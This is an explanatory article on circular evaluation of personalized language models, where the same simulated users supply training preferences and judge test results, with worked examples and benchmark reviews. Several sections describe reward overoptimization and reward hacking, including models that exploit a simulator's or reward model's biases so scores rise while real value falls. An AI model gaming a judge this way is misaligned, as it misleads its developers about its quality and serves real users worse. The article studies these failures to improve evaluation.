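# Training and Testing Personalized AI Models on the Same Simulated Users

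## How simulated users came to supply both the training data and the test

A personalized language model adapts its answers to one user, based on a profile, past choices or past conversations. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from tailoring answers to a type of user or to the general public. It also identifies a persistent problem in the field, which is that few datasets contain good labels written by the users themselves, so it is hard to tell whether a model has adapted to anyone. Developers have made up for the missing data by having another language model play the user. This model is called a simulated user, or simulator, and the written description it acts out is called a persona. Problems arise when the same simulator chooses the answers that train the personalized model and later judges whether the training worked.

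### Learning from choices

The usual training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one the user prefers. The format caught on because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one.

A formula called the Bradley-Terry model turns choices into scores. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and sets the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

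P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

If the scores are equal, the chance that A is preferred is 50%. If A leads by one point, it is about 73%, and by two points, about 88%. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap between the scores.

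A reward model is a language model adapted to output that score instead of text. It is trained to score the answers people chose above the ones they rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes a three-step method: fine-tune a language model on demonstrations, fit a reward model to human comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the fine-tuned model from changing too much during reinforcement learning, because the reward model's scores are only reliable for answers like those it was trained on.

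Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that any model trained under that penalty implicitly defines a reward. An answer's reward is a constant times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since training began, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and DPO can train the language model directly on the pairs. Both methods train the model to give answers that score highly under the preferences of whoever supplied the labels.

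The standard reward model does not account for who is choosing between answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove that it amounts to a majority vote. If seven people in ten always want the blunt answer and three never do, the model learns a 70% preference for bluntness and applies it to all ten. It is then off by 30 percentage points for each of the seven and 70 for each of the three. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes an even split, in which one user wants formal answers and another wants casual ones. The shared score comes out about equal for both styles and serves neither user.

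The solution is to link each part of the training process to a user. Each preference pair includes a label for the user who gave it, and the reward model becomes a separate scoring function for each user. In the personalized version of DPO that Li and colleagues propose, the language model learns a short block of numbers for each user, which goes before the prompt and changes the answer. The training objective combines a term for the specific user with one for a generic user, so that users with no history still get reasonable defaults.

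### Why real users are scarce

All of this needs many labels from identifiable people. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a label from a language model costs less than a cent.

From the start, researchers openly used the same simulated annotators for training and testing. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built 13 simulated annotators from various commercial models and instructions, at $6 per thousand labels, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost. These annotators labeled the training pairs, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random to imitate human inconsistency. The same 13, without the flips, then compared the trained models with a reference model to produce win rates, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer was preferred. AlpacaFarm was meant for comparing training methods, and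 the researchers checked it by running the methods through a parallel pipeline in which people did both the labeling and the comparing. The rankings from the two pipelines correlated at 0.98, or 0.94 counting only the models the researchers had trained themselves.

AlpacaFarm was imitating a crowd, though. A single GPT-4 annotator agreed with the human labels 65% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 66% of the time, so the annotator imitated the crowd about as well as possible. But a personalized model has to learn the cases where people disagree, and a simulator can match the crowd's rate of agreement while getting any one person's preferences wrong.

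A bigger obstacle than money may be that a label covers only the two answers a person chose between. When a new model writes new answers, the old labels can't settle which is better. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the richest public collection of personal preferences, holds 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers from 1,500 people, with each rating tied to a pseudonymous profile. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought participants back to judge models trained on those ratings, and 530 of the 1,500 took part. At £12 an hour and 52 minutes on average, their pay comes to roughly £5,500, which is manageable. But the sessions covered only four models, and a developer who changes one setting and retrains would need to bring everybody back to judge the new one.

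Simulators are always available, which is why Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) turned to synthetic people for their benchmark, *PERSONA*. In *PersonaEval*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) present persona simulators as a way to run repeatable tests in parallel and at scale. By 2026, Kirk and colleagues were describing simulated users as the typical test for methods that learn personal preferences.

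The drawback of synthetic preference data is harder to see than the savings. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of noise but not of bias, so a model trained on a million cheap labels with the same bias will learn that bias thoroughly.

### One user, four points of entry

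Dorota is an invented user, a 44-year-old hospital pharmacist who works nights. She wants the answer in the first line and can't stand a machine that sympathizes with her. A developer who has never met her, or anyone like her, wants a model that suits her. The developer can use a simulator at four points in the work.

The developer starts by creating a persona from a few facts, perhaps taken from a census record. A language model expands them into a page about Dorota, a pharmacist, describing her habits, values and impatience. The page also includes any traits the model tends to give pharmacists.

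Next, a language model writes two candidate replies to Dorota's prompt, "How do I sleep after a night shift?" If both replies open with a line of sympathy, her choice between them can't teach the model to leave it out.

To label the training preferences, the simulator reads Dorota's persona and picks the reply she would prefer for each of a few hundred prompts. The personalized model then trains on these labels.

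Finally, the trained model and an untrained one both answer a new test prompt, and the simulator, again playing Dorota, picks the better answer. Over many prompts, the trained model might win 70% of the time.

Now suppose the simulator slightly favors answers with a warm opening, whichever persona it is playing. When the persona asks for brevity, the simulator correctly picks short replies, but among those it leans toward the warm ones, which is wrong for Dorota. The difference between the simulator's score for an answer and the answer's value to the real user is simulator error. The training labels contain both the preference for brevity and the error, so the model learns both, and the test rewards both. The 70% is therefore part real improvement and part inflation from the shared error, and we can't tell from the number alone how much comes from each.

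Warmth is a made-up example, but real simulators do differ from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people take the simulator's place on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too uniform and too cooperative. They gave all their information up front, and when the assistant made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas people pushed back. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes how a model in training can earn approval without succeeding at the task when the simulator tends to agree with its errors.

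### Circular evaluation and its grades

An evaluation is circular when its verdicts come from the same simulator that supplied the training preferences, or from a closely related one. The definition covers preference labels and verdicts because they determine what counts as a good answer, the labels in training and the verdicts in scoring. A simulator that only wrote the persona can still misrepresent Dorota, but that doesn't make the evaluation circular.

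The overlap comes in degrees.

| Overlap between labels and verdict | In Dorota's case |
|---|---|
| Same model, same instructions, same persona | The simulator that chose her training answers judges her test answers |
| Same model, new personas | That simulator now plays a student who never appeared in training |
| Same model family | Another version from the same company plays Dorota |
| Different models with similar training | A rival company's model plays Dorota |

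Some evidence supports this order. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text from one language model and had related and unrelated models judge them. Their score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average that the student gets from the two judges in a pair. The score was 23.6% when the same model wrote the training text and judged the student, 8.9% when the judge was a sibling from the same series, and 2.8% when it was a more distant relation in the same family. These sizes don't carry over directly, because the study used ordinary chat benchmarks with no personas, and the 23.6% fell to 5.2% when the source model supplied only preference labels and the student was trained with DPO. That drop also suggests that the second point of entry deserves watching, since a model that writes the training answers can pass on its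 style with them.

The approach in the bottom row of the table solves only part of the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies and architectures, so the problem may well grow as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on a legal benchmark. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Dorota's tastes have no answer key, unlike legal questions, so extending these results from shared mistakes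 to shared preferences is an inference. Still, they are a reason not to assume that simulators from different companies will cancel out each other's errors.

### Why new prompts and new personas do not help

Careful developers hold back some prompts, and sometimes some personas, for the test. This guards against memorization, because a model that had only stored its few hundred training pairs would do badly on new ones.

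Testing on new prompts and personas does not remove the kind of simulator error described above, because that error is in the scoring rather than in the training pairs. Some of a simulator's error may be specific to one prompt or persona, and new ones will expose a model that has fitted to it. The rest affects everything the simulator scores. For example, a simulator that gives credit for a warm opening does so whether the question is about tax or sleep, and whether the user is a student or a pharmacist. A model that has learned this shared error will benefit from it whenever the same simulator does the scoring. In the *Preference Leakage* experiments, the test questions came from different collections than the training prompts, and the 23.6% still appeared. Giving the judge new instructions did not help either, as the bias went from 17.8 to 18.3 on a measure where zero means no favoritism.

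The size of the common part depends on how much a simulator's characters differ from one another. Two papers suggest that the differences may be small, in which case a thousand personas would amount to far fewer than a thousand distinct judges. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports a recurring finding that instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use as simulators, fall back on the same assistant-like language whatever character they play. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) examined 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between their range of behavior and that of real users.

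A score can still be accurate when the same simulated users supply both the training data and the test. If the simulator modeled Dorota accurately, the 70% would apply to her as well. It is still unclear when a gain with simulated users means a gain for real people.

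## What a circular test can and cannot measure

Every score from a simulator combines the value the answer has for the real user with the simulator's error. With S for the score, V for the value and E for the error, an answer y to a prompt x gets

S(x, y) = V(x, y) + E(x, y)

The equation holds by definition. Average it over the test prompts, once for the model before training and once for the model after, and the difference is

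reported gain = real gain + change in simulator error

A circular test supplies only the number on the left.

Some of a simulator's scoring errors don't affect the measured gain of one model over another. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits a judge's error into an offset for the prompt and a part that depends on the answer. If a simulator scores every answer about tax one point too high, both models' scores rise by a point and the gain stays the same. A bonus for warm openings can change the gain, because one model may use more of them than the other.

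The subtraction works on scores, so a win rate must first be converted into a lead in points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 70% in Dorota's case corresponds to a lead of 0.85 points. If 0.5 of that came from the warm openings, the real lead is 0.35, and Dorota herself would pick the trained model about 59% of the time, assuming all prompts are alike.

Adding test prompts reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove the change in simulator error. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so four times as many prompts halve it. The change in simulator error is an average over prompts, and a bigger test only brings that average closer to its expected value, which need not be zero. The developer gets a more precise result that still includes this error.

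The gain with real users can be close to zero. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained an assistant in conversations with a language model that role-played the user, while two judge models scored each conversation. When tested with the same simulated user and judges, the assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. In a study with 283 participants, people chose the trained assistant over the untrained one 50.6% of the time (95% interval: 46.5% to 54.9%). The study covered only writing tasks. Its result is consistent with a small improvement, but hard to reconcile with one as large as the 20-point rise suggests.

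### When the ranking is still right

Often a developer only wants to know which of two models is better. Suppose model A is better than model B. The simulator ranks B first only if its errors favor B by more than A's real lead. Errors can therefore be large without changing the ranking, as long as they raise both models' scores by about the same amount.

Suppose an answer's fit, f, is how well it meets the user's need, and its quirk, q, is how much it talks about the user's hobby. A user named Dorota asks about sleep. Her persona lists growing dahlias as her hobby, and the simulator gives credit for mentioning them, so it scores the answer f + q. Dorota finds the mentions mildly annoying, so the answer is worth f − 0.5q to her. The simulator's error is the difference, 1.5q. The developer tries two changes to the model.

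| Change | Simulator's score | Value to Dorota | Simulator error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: f rises by 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| B: q rises by 2 | +2 | −1 | +3 |

The simulator scores change B at 2 points and change A at 1, but Dorota actually gains a point from A and loses one from B. The simulator's error favors B by 3 points, which exceeds A's real advantage of 2 points and reverses the ranking. Against the unchanged model, B wins 88% of comparisons with the simulator and would win 27% with Dorota. Increasing the test from 100 prompts to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the 88% from about 3 percentage points to 0.3, but it does not bring the estimate closer to 27%.

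A simulator can also rank two changes correctly while scoring a loss as an improvement. If change B had raised q by only 0.5, the simulator would have scored it +0.5 and correctly put A first, but Dorota would have lost a quarter of a point from B.

AlpacaFarm reports a case in which simulated annotators seem to reverse the human ranking of two models, one fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations and the other on 52,000. Human judges gave them win rates of 44.3% and 40.7% against the same reference model, a 3.6-point lead for the smaller dataset. The simulated annotators gave them 36.7% and 39.2%, a 2.5-point lead for the larger one. Each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points, so chance may explain some of the reversal. A simulator is most likely to misorder models that are this close, and a developer who tunes one setting at a time is mostly comparing such models.

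### What a second simulator catches

The obvious precaution is to test with another simulator. Suppose one from a different company also rewards the dahlias, but less, and scores f + 0.4q. It gives change A +1 and change B +0.8, so it correctly ranks A first, which reveals the original ranking as wrong. But it still scores B as an improvement over the unchanged model, with a win rate of 69%. Any simulator that scores f + cq ranks the two changes correctly when c is below 0.5, but it shows that B is harmful only when c is below zero, meaning that it penalizes the quirk as Dorota does.

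Change B scores 1.2 points lower on the second simulator than on the first. The first simulator's error on B was 3 points, so comparing the two simulators detects only the 1.2 points of error that they don't share and misses the remaining 1.8. Averaging their scores is worse than using the second simulator alone, because the average is f + 0.7q, which puts B back in front by 1.4 to 1.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can recover the shared part of the judges' errors from the scores alone. If you add credit for any property of the answers to their real quality and subtract the same credit from every judge's error, the scores don't change. In the example, the developer would see +2 and +0.8 whether Dorota disliked hearing about her dahlias or enjoyed it. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence or an extra assumption about how the errors behave.

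How many errors two simulators share depends partly on whether they come from the same pretraining run. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The 25 resulting reward models were about equally accurate on held-out preferences. One of them then picked the best of several answers, and the others scored its picks. Reward models from the same pretraining run also overrated the picks, while those from other runs scored them significantly lower. Averaging five reward models reduced the problem but did not remove errors that all five shared, such as scoring formulaic answer formats too highly, and the assistants trained this way overused those formats.

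Current models from rival companies have a good deal in common as well. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on preference pairs with known labels. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts n judges with average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

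effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. At the level of correlation among those nine, adding more judges would not raise that figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right when they all agreed.

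Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, so a weaker simulator might add more information than another strong one. However, all of these tasks have reference answers, which questions of taste lack.

### Why training makes it worse

If a developer changes a model for an unrelated reason, such as speed, the model may mention hobbies more often or less often, and over many such changes the errors would partly cancel. But training on the simulator's labels pushes the mentions in one direction.

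If each training step raises both f and q by 0.1, the simulator's score rises by 0.2 per step and the value to Dorota rises by 0.05, so a quarter of the reported gain is real. Now suppose f can't go above 1, because there is a limit to how well an answer can fit, while the model can always say more about dahlias.

| Training steps | Simulator's score | Value to Dorota |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
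| 20 | 3 | 0 |
| 30 | 4 | −0.5 |

The matched test shows steady progress throughout, and Dorota was best off at step ten.

This pattern, in which a stand-in score keeps rising while the thing it stands for stalls and then falls, is called reward overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and tracked its gold score. For the optimization, they used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one.

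They expressed the gold score R in terms of a distance d, the square root of a standard measure of how far the answer probabilities have moved from where they started:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α governs the early rise in the gold score, and β governs its later decline. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the decline.

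Part of the effect is ordinary selection. If the stand-in score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are both normally distributed, the share of the gain that is real equals the true score's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, half the gain is real. Choosing from more answers increases the overstatement, but slowly. Afrin and Shihab show that, apart from the harmless prompt offset, the best-scoring of K answers is overrated on average by at most √(2v log K), where v measures the spread of the judges' averaged error. Going from 16 answers to 1,024 raises that limit from 2.4√v to 3.7√v.

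This kind of selection would make the true score lag behind the reward model's score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

The test simulator in a circular evaluation plays the same role as the gold model in Gao and colleagues' setup. If a personalized model exploits flaws in a reward model trained on the simulator's labels, its score from the simulator will fall, and the developer can stop training in time. This test cannot detect flaws in the simulator itself. Gao and colleagues name the equivalent gap, between their labels and what people actually want, as the main limitation of their study.

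The two kinds of flaw help explain a result in AlpacaFarm. Dubois and colleagues trained models on labels from humans, from their pool of 13 noisy simulated annotators, or from a single GPT-4 annotator, and had the same source judge the results. With the humans and the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell with further optimization. With GPT-4 alone, they kept rising, and best-of-1024 sampling looked much better than reinforcement learning, in strong disagreement with the human results. The researchers attribute the difference to variability. On their measure of inconsistency, the humans scored 0.35, the noisy pool 0.43 and GPT-4 only 0.1. Inconsistent labels produce a flawed reward model, and the model in training exploits the flaws. A consistent simulator is easier to imitate, so the fall in win rates that would signal a problem disappears, even if the simulator has errors of its own.

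The noisy pool reproduced the human curve, but training on its labels did not improve the model's win rate with people. Reinforcement learning on those labels raised the simulated win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, but crowdworkers gave the trained model 43%, compared with 44% for the model it started from. In the terms used here, the ten-point reported gain was all simulator error. With the crowdworkers, a model trained on GPT-4's labels reached 50%, and one trained on human labels reached 55%. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the noisy pool is suited to comparing training methods and that a single consistent annotator is better for training a model people will use.

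Later work extends Gao's results but shares their limitation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the model may move from its starting point. When K isn't the constraint, going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the gain by only 1.4. The gold judge was again a reward model, so this result describes how the simulator's score rises with more simulated labels. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that overoptimization also occurs with DPO, even before the first pass through the training data is complete.

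When a task has right answers, researchers don't need a gold model. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's training reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger held-out set had dropped by 43 percentage points. A personalized model can go wrong in the same way, but without an answer key, the developer would see only the rising reward.

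### How circular evaluation differs from related errors

Several better-known mistakes also inflate test results, and the usual cures for them don't all carry over.

| Error | What causes the inflation | Do new test items from the same source cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set leakage | The model saw the test questions in training | Yes |
| A judge's liking for its own text | The judge wrote the answers it scores | No |
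| Double dipping | One dataset both selects a result and confirms it | Yes |
| Inverse crime | One mathematical model both creates and interprets the data | No |
| Circular evaluation | One simulator supplies both the labels and the verdicts | No |

In the preference leakage experiments, Li and colleagues found the most score inflation in the smallest models, even though leakage depends on memory and larger models tend to memorize more. The reason may be that small models pick up little beyond repeated surface habits such as format.

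A judge can favor its own text without any training link, and the same is true of a related bias that Kim and colleagues measured. Judges overrated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. In a circular evaluation, the judge may have written none of the text it scores, so forbidding models to grade their own output does not solve the problem.

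Double dipping comes from statistics, and its best-known account is a brain imaging paper, *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009). The researchers used a whole dataset to choose which points in the brain to study, and only then split it into training and test halves. A simple classifier could apparently tell from brain activity which task a person was doing, with over 90% accuracy. It did equally well on random numbers. When the researchers chose the points using independent data, accuracy fell to chance for both the task and the random numbers. Of 134 brain imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one analysis with this kind of flaw. A second scan fixes double dipping because its noise is independent of the first scan's. New prompts scored by the same simulator can repeat its systematic errors, much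 as a second scan from a miscalibrated machine would.

The closest parallel to a circular test is the "inverse crime", a term from research on inverse problems. Solving an inverse problem means working backward from measurements to their cause, such as finding an object's shape from the sound it scatters. Researchers often test their methods on synthetic measurements computed from a known shape. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) traces the term to the mathematicians David Colton and Rainer Kress, who used it for computing these measurements with the same model that the method uses to interpret them. They warned that success under those conditions is trivial, and asked for two models with "no connection" to each other.

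Wirgin partly defends the inverse crime. In one example, he computed the wave a mirror reflects and used the same equation to find the mirror's position. He got the right position along with infinitely many wrong ones, which showed that one measurement could never determine the position but that adding a second frequency would. A circular test can reveal similar limits in personalization. If a method can't recover a simulated user's preferences from twenty choices, even when the same simulator supplies the correct answers, it is unlikely to work for Dorota. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of a medical imaging technique based on electrical measurements, also treats the same-model test as a check for bugs, to be followed by a test on data from an independent model.

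Wirgin's other objection applies to cross-simulator tests. When he created data with a quadratic model and interpreted it with a linear one, he got the wrong answer, and the relative error grew with both the mismatch between the models and the size of the true value. Similarly, a model that does badly with a second simulator may have learned the first one's quirks, or the second may have quirks that no real user has.

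Machine learning researchers have faced this criticism before. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) concedes that it arguably commits the inverse crime, since one process generates both the training and the test images. Its defense is that it only compares training objectives, with everything else equal, and that their ranking held when the researchers varied the blur in the test images. This is the ranking condition again, and it depends on the objectives gaining about equally from the shared process. *AdjointFlow* (2026) goes further by training on wave data from one numerical scheme and testing on data from coarser ones. Those schemes all approximate the same known equations, so physicists can tell which is closer to the truth. There are no such equations for Dorota, and two language models playing her can agree closely while both differ greatly from how she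 behaves.

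## Published benchmarks and who plays the user in them

Whether a benchmark for personalized models is circular depends on which models fill its roles, and most papers name those models. The overlap is greatest in PERSONA, the benchmark of synthetic people, where GPT-4 is involved at all four points of entry.

### PERSONA

Castricato and colleagues drew attributes such as age and income from Census Bureau survey records, then added personality scores from published statistics and quirks from a hand-picked list. They had GPT-4 write the open-ended parts and remove inconsistent profiles. The resulting 1,586 personas include a 73-year-old retired manager who was born in the Philippines and gardens, and a ten-year-old who prefers to express herself by drawing.

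The prompts are the 3,868 questions from PRISM that GPT-4 classed as controversial. GPT-4 first answered each question without seeing the persona, as if for an average user. It then read the persona and rewrote the answer to suit it, and the dataset marks the rewrite as preferred. Each persona has 200 of these pairs, half for training and half for testing, for a total of 317,200.

The researchers assumed that a persona always prefers the answer written for it, and labeled the data that way without having a real or simulated user choose between the two answers. To check this assumption, they had GPT-4 role-play the personas and choose, and it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. But GPT-4 had also written the rewrites to please those personas, so the 96% mainly shows that GPT-4 is consistent with itself.

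The rewriting instructions also add a preference for short answers that doesn't come from any persona. For every user, GPT-4 is told that the person likes short answers and will hate long ones, and that the rewrite must have fewer tokens than the original. If GPT-4 complied, a model could predict every label by picking the shorter answer, without reading the persona. A useful control would be to offer the retired manager a rewrite made for the ten-year-old. If that rewrite still beat the original about 96% of the time, the labels would carry little information about either persona.

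Castricato and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4 as the test evaluator as well. They wanted to judge models under the same distribution of preferences that had produced the data, so that other researchers could reproduce the test. They had GPT-4 write all the answers so that differences in the writers' ability would not obscure how well an answer fits the user.

GPT-4 does not seem to have simply favored models from its own company. When existing models had up to 16 attempts at each question, Meta's Llama 3 70B overtook every OpenAI model in the comparison. But none of those models had trained on PERSONA's pairs, so the result doesn't show how much such training would inflate a score.

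### Eighty people imitating twenty personas

PERSONA does have a human check. Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people online and assigned four to each of 20 personas. Each participant chose between answers to ten questions, and the researchers compared the majority choice with GPT-4's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

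GPT-4's values were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If chance agreement is 50%, that means the same choice 80–90% of the time.

These participants were told to set their own tastes aside and adopt the mindset of someone who "may or may not actually exist." The check therefore measures whether GPT-4 and a crowdworker draw the same conclusions from a description. Both might conclude from Dorota's persona that a pharmacist would enjoy a paragraph on how melatonin works, even though she wants the answer in the first line.

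GPT-4 can agree closely with crowdworkers and still often fail to match the person whose choices they are guessing. Suppose crowdworkers guess Dorota's choices correctly 60% of the time, and GPT-4 agrees with the crowdworkers 90% of the time. GPT-4 then matches Dorota's choices between 50% and 70% of the time, reaching 70% only if all its disagreements with the crowdworkers fall on questions they got wrong.

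Castricato and colleagues conclude that role-play can support a realistic testbed "without the need for human participants". Their evidence supports the narrower claim that GPT-4 reads a persona much as a crowdworker does. This check matters because a simulator that failed it would be of little use. They acknowledge that the simulated feedback may not match real preferences.

### PersonalLLM, a circle without personas

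Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) did not use role-play in *PersonalLLM*, partly because it produced too little disagreement between simulated users. When they had a reward model score answers on behalf of 500 written personas, more than half of the personas preferred the same answer out of eight for close to 90% of prompts.

Their alternative builds users from ten publicly available reward models. Each simulated user i is a set of ten weights, and the user's score for an answer is a weighted average:

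Rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁RM₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂RM₂(x, y) + … + wᵢ₁₀RM₁₀(x, y)

Here RM₁ to RM₁₀ are the reward models' scores, and each user's weights add up to one. The researchers draw the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly they are spread across the reward models. With a very small α, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so there are in effect ten types of user. With a large α, all users have nearly the same weights. At the intermediate values the researchers favored, only about half the prompts had an answer that most users preferred.

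In the main experiment, each of 1,000 simulated users has a history of five prompts. For each prompt, the user's formula picks the best and worst of eight existing answers. An assistant, Llama 3 8B, reads some of this history and answers a new prompt, and the formula scores the answer. The assistant's weights don't change, so the history takes the place of training data, but the test is still circular because the same formula produces the evidence about the user and scores the assistant's answer.

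Because the weights add up to one, if all ten reward models overrate something by a point, so does every simulated user. Zollo and colleagues found that most of their simulated users tended to prefer educational answers and dislike very formal ones, though to different degrees. If real people are more divided about formality, an assistant that ignores those who like it would lose little on this benchmark.

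Another of their results shows that an assistant's score can rise without personalization. The researchers gave the assistant the answers that the user's formula had scored lowest and labeled them as the user's favorites. The assistant still scored better than it did with no history. They think this is probably because all eight models that wrote the answers were stronger than the assistant, so even the lowest-scoring answers were good examples to copy. A developer who compared only the versions with and without history could mistake this general improvement for adaptation to the user.

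To see whether the simulated population resembles a real one, Zollo and colleagues gave it questions from OpinionQA, a dataset of US opinion surveys. For each question, they measured the distance between the distributions of simulated and real answers and subtracted it from one. The population scored 0.839, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study, and it was the closest match for 59 of 60 demographic groups.

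This check compares proportions. If 40% of Americans and 40% of simulated users worry about hiring software, the match on that question is perfect, even though no simulated user corresponds to any particular American. Opinions about hiring software are also a weak guide to which of two chatbot answers someone would prefer. In the same comparison, an early OpenAI model called ada scored about 0.8 for most groups, while the later text-davinci-003, trained to follow instructions, scored about 0.7. A population may therefore score higher for having scattered opinions than for having realistic ones.

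### Other ways of dividing the roles

More recent benchmarks divide the work among several models. *PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants on tasks such as booking a restaurant for a simulated user. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RealPref, which tests whether an assistant can pick up a preference from a long conversation history and act on it. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same task to users with different needs. All three are used only to test models, not to train them.

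*Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers both training and testing. Its PersonaGym generates conversations with simulated users, and the resulting dataset, PersonaAtlas, has about 2,000 personas and over 10,000 conversations.

| Benchmark | Persona | Answers or conversations | Training preferences | Test verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
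| PERSONA | Census records and GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's rewrite always wins | GPT-4 |
| PersonalLLM | Random weights on ten reward models | Eight language models | The weighted reward models | The same weighted reward models |
| PersonaGym and PersonaAtlas | List of traits, turned into instructions by a language model | A simulated user and assistant | Examples from GPT-5.2, rewards from GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 |
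| PersonaLens | PRISM demographics and a language model | Claude 3 Sonnet as the user, with the tested assistant | None | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| RealPref | Short public descriptions and GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 for the history, the tested assistant for the answers | None | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| PersonaChatBench | Persona cards for each field | A simulated user, with the tested assistant | None | Mainly GPT-6 Luna |

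A benchmark that supplies no training preferences isn't circular by itself, but a developer can make it circular by training on preferences from the model that plays the user. This happens, for example, when a developer trains a model on preferences from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then reports its PersonaLens score. Readers can detect this only if the developer names the model that supplied the preferences.

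Ma and colleagues used their data to train a small model that rewrites a user's prompt, based on past conversations, before another model answers it. GPT-5.2 wrote the examples for the first stage. In the second, GPT-4o-mini rewarded accurate guesses about who the user was and rewrites that led to better answers for the persona. GPT-5.2 then judged the test, where rewriting prompts raised the average personalization score from 5.41 to 7.20, compared with 6.94 for pasting the conversation history in front of the prompt.

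The overlap matters most for the last 0.26 points, because the prompt rewriter was the only method compared that had trained on GPT-5.2's text. Any favoritism would have to be indirect, though, because GPT-5.2 was judging answers written by Llama 3.3 70B, and GPT-5.2's style could affect those answers only through the rewritten prompts. The reward judge and the test judge also come from the same company, so this design has the "same model family" grade of overlap.

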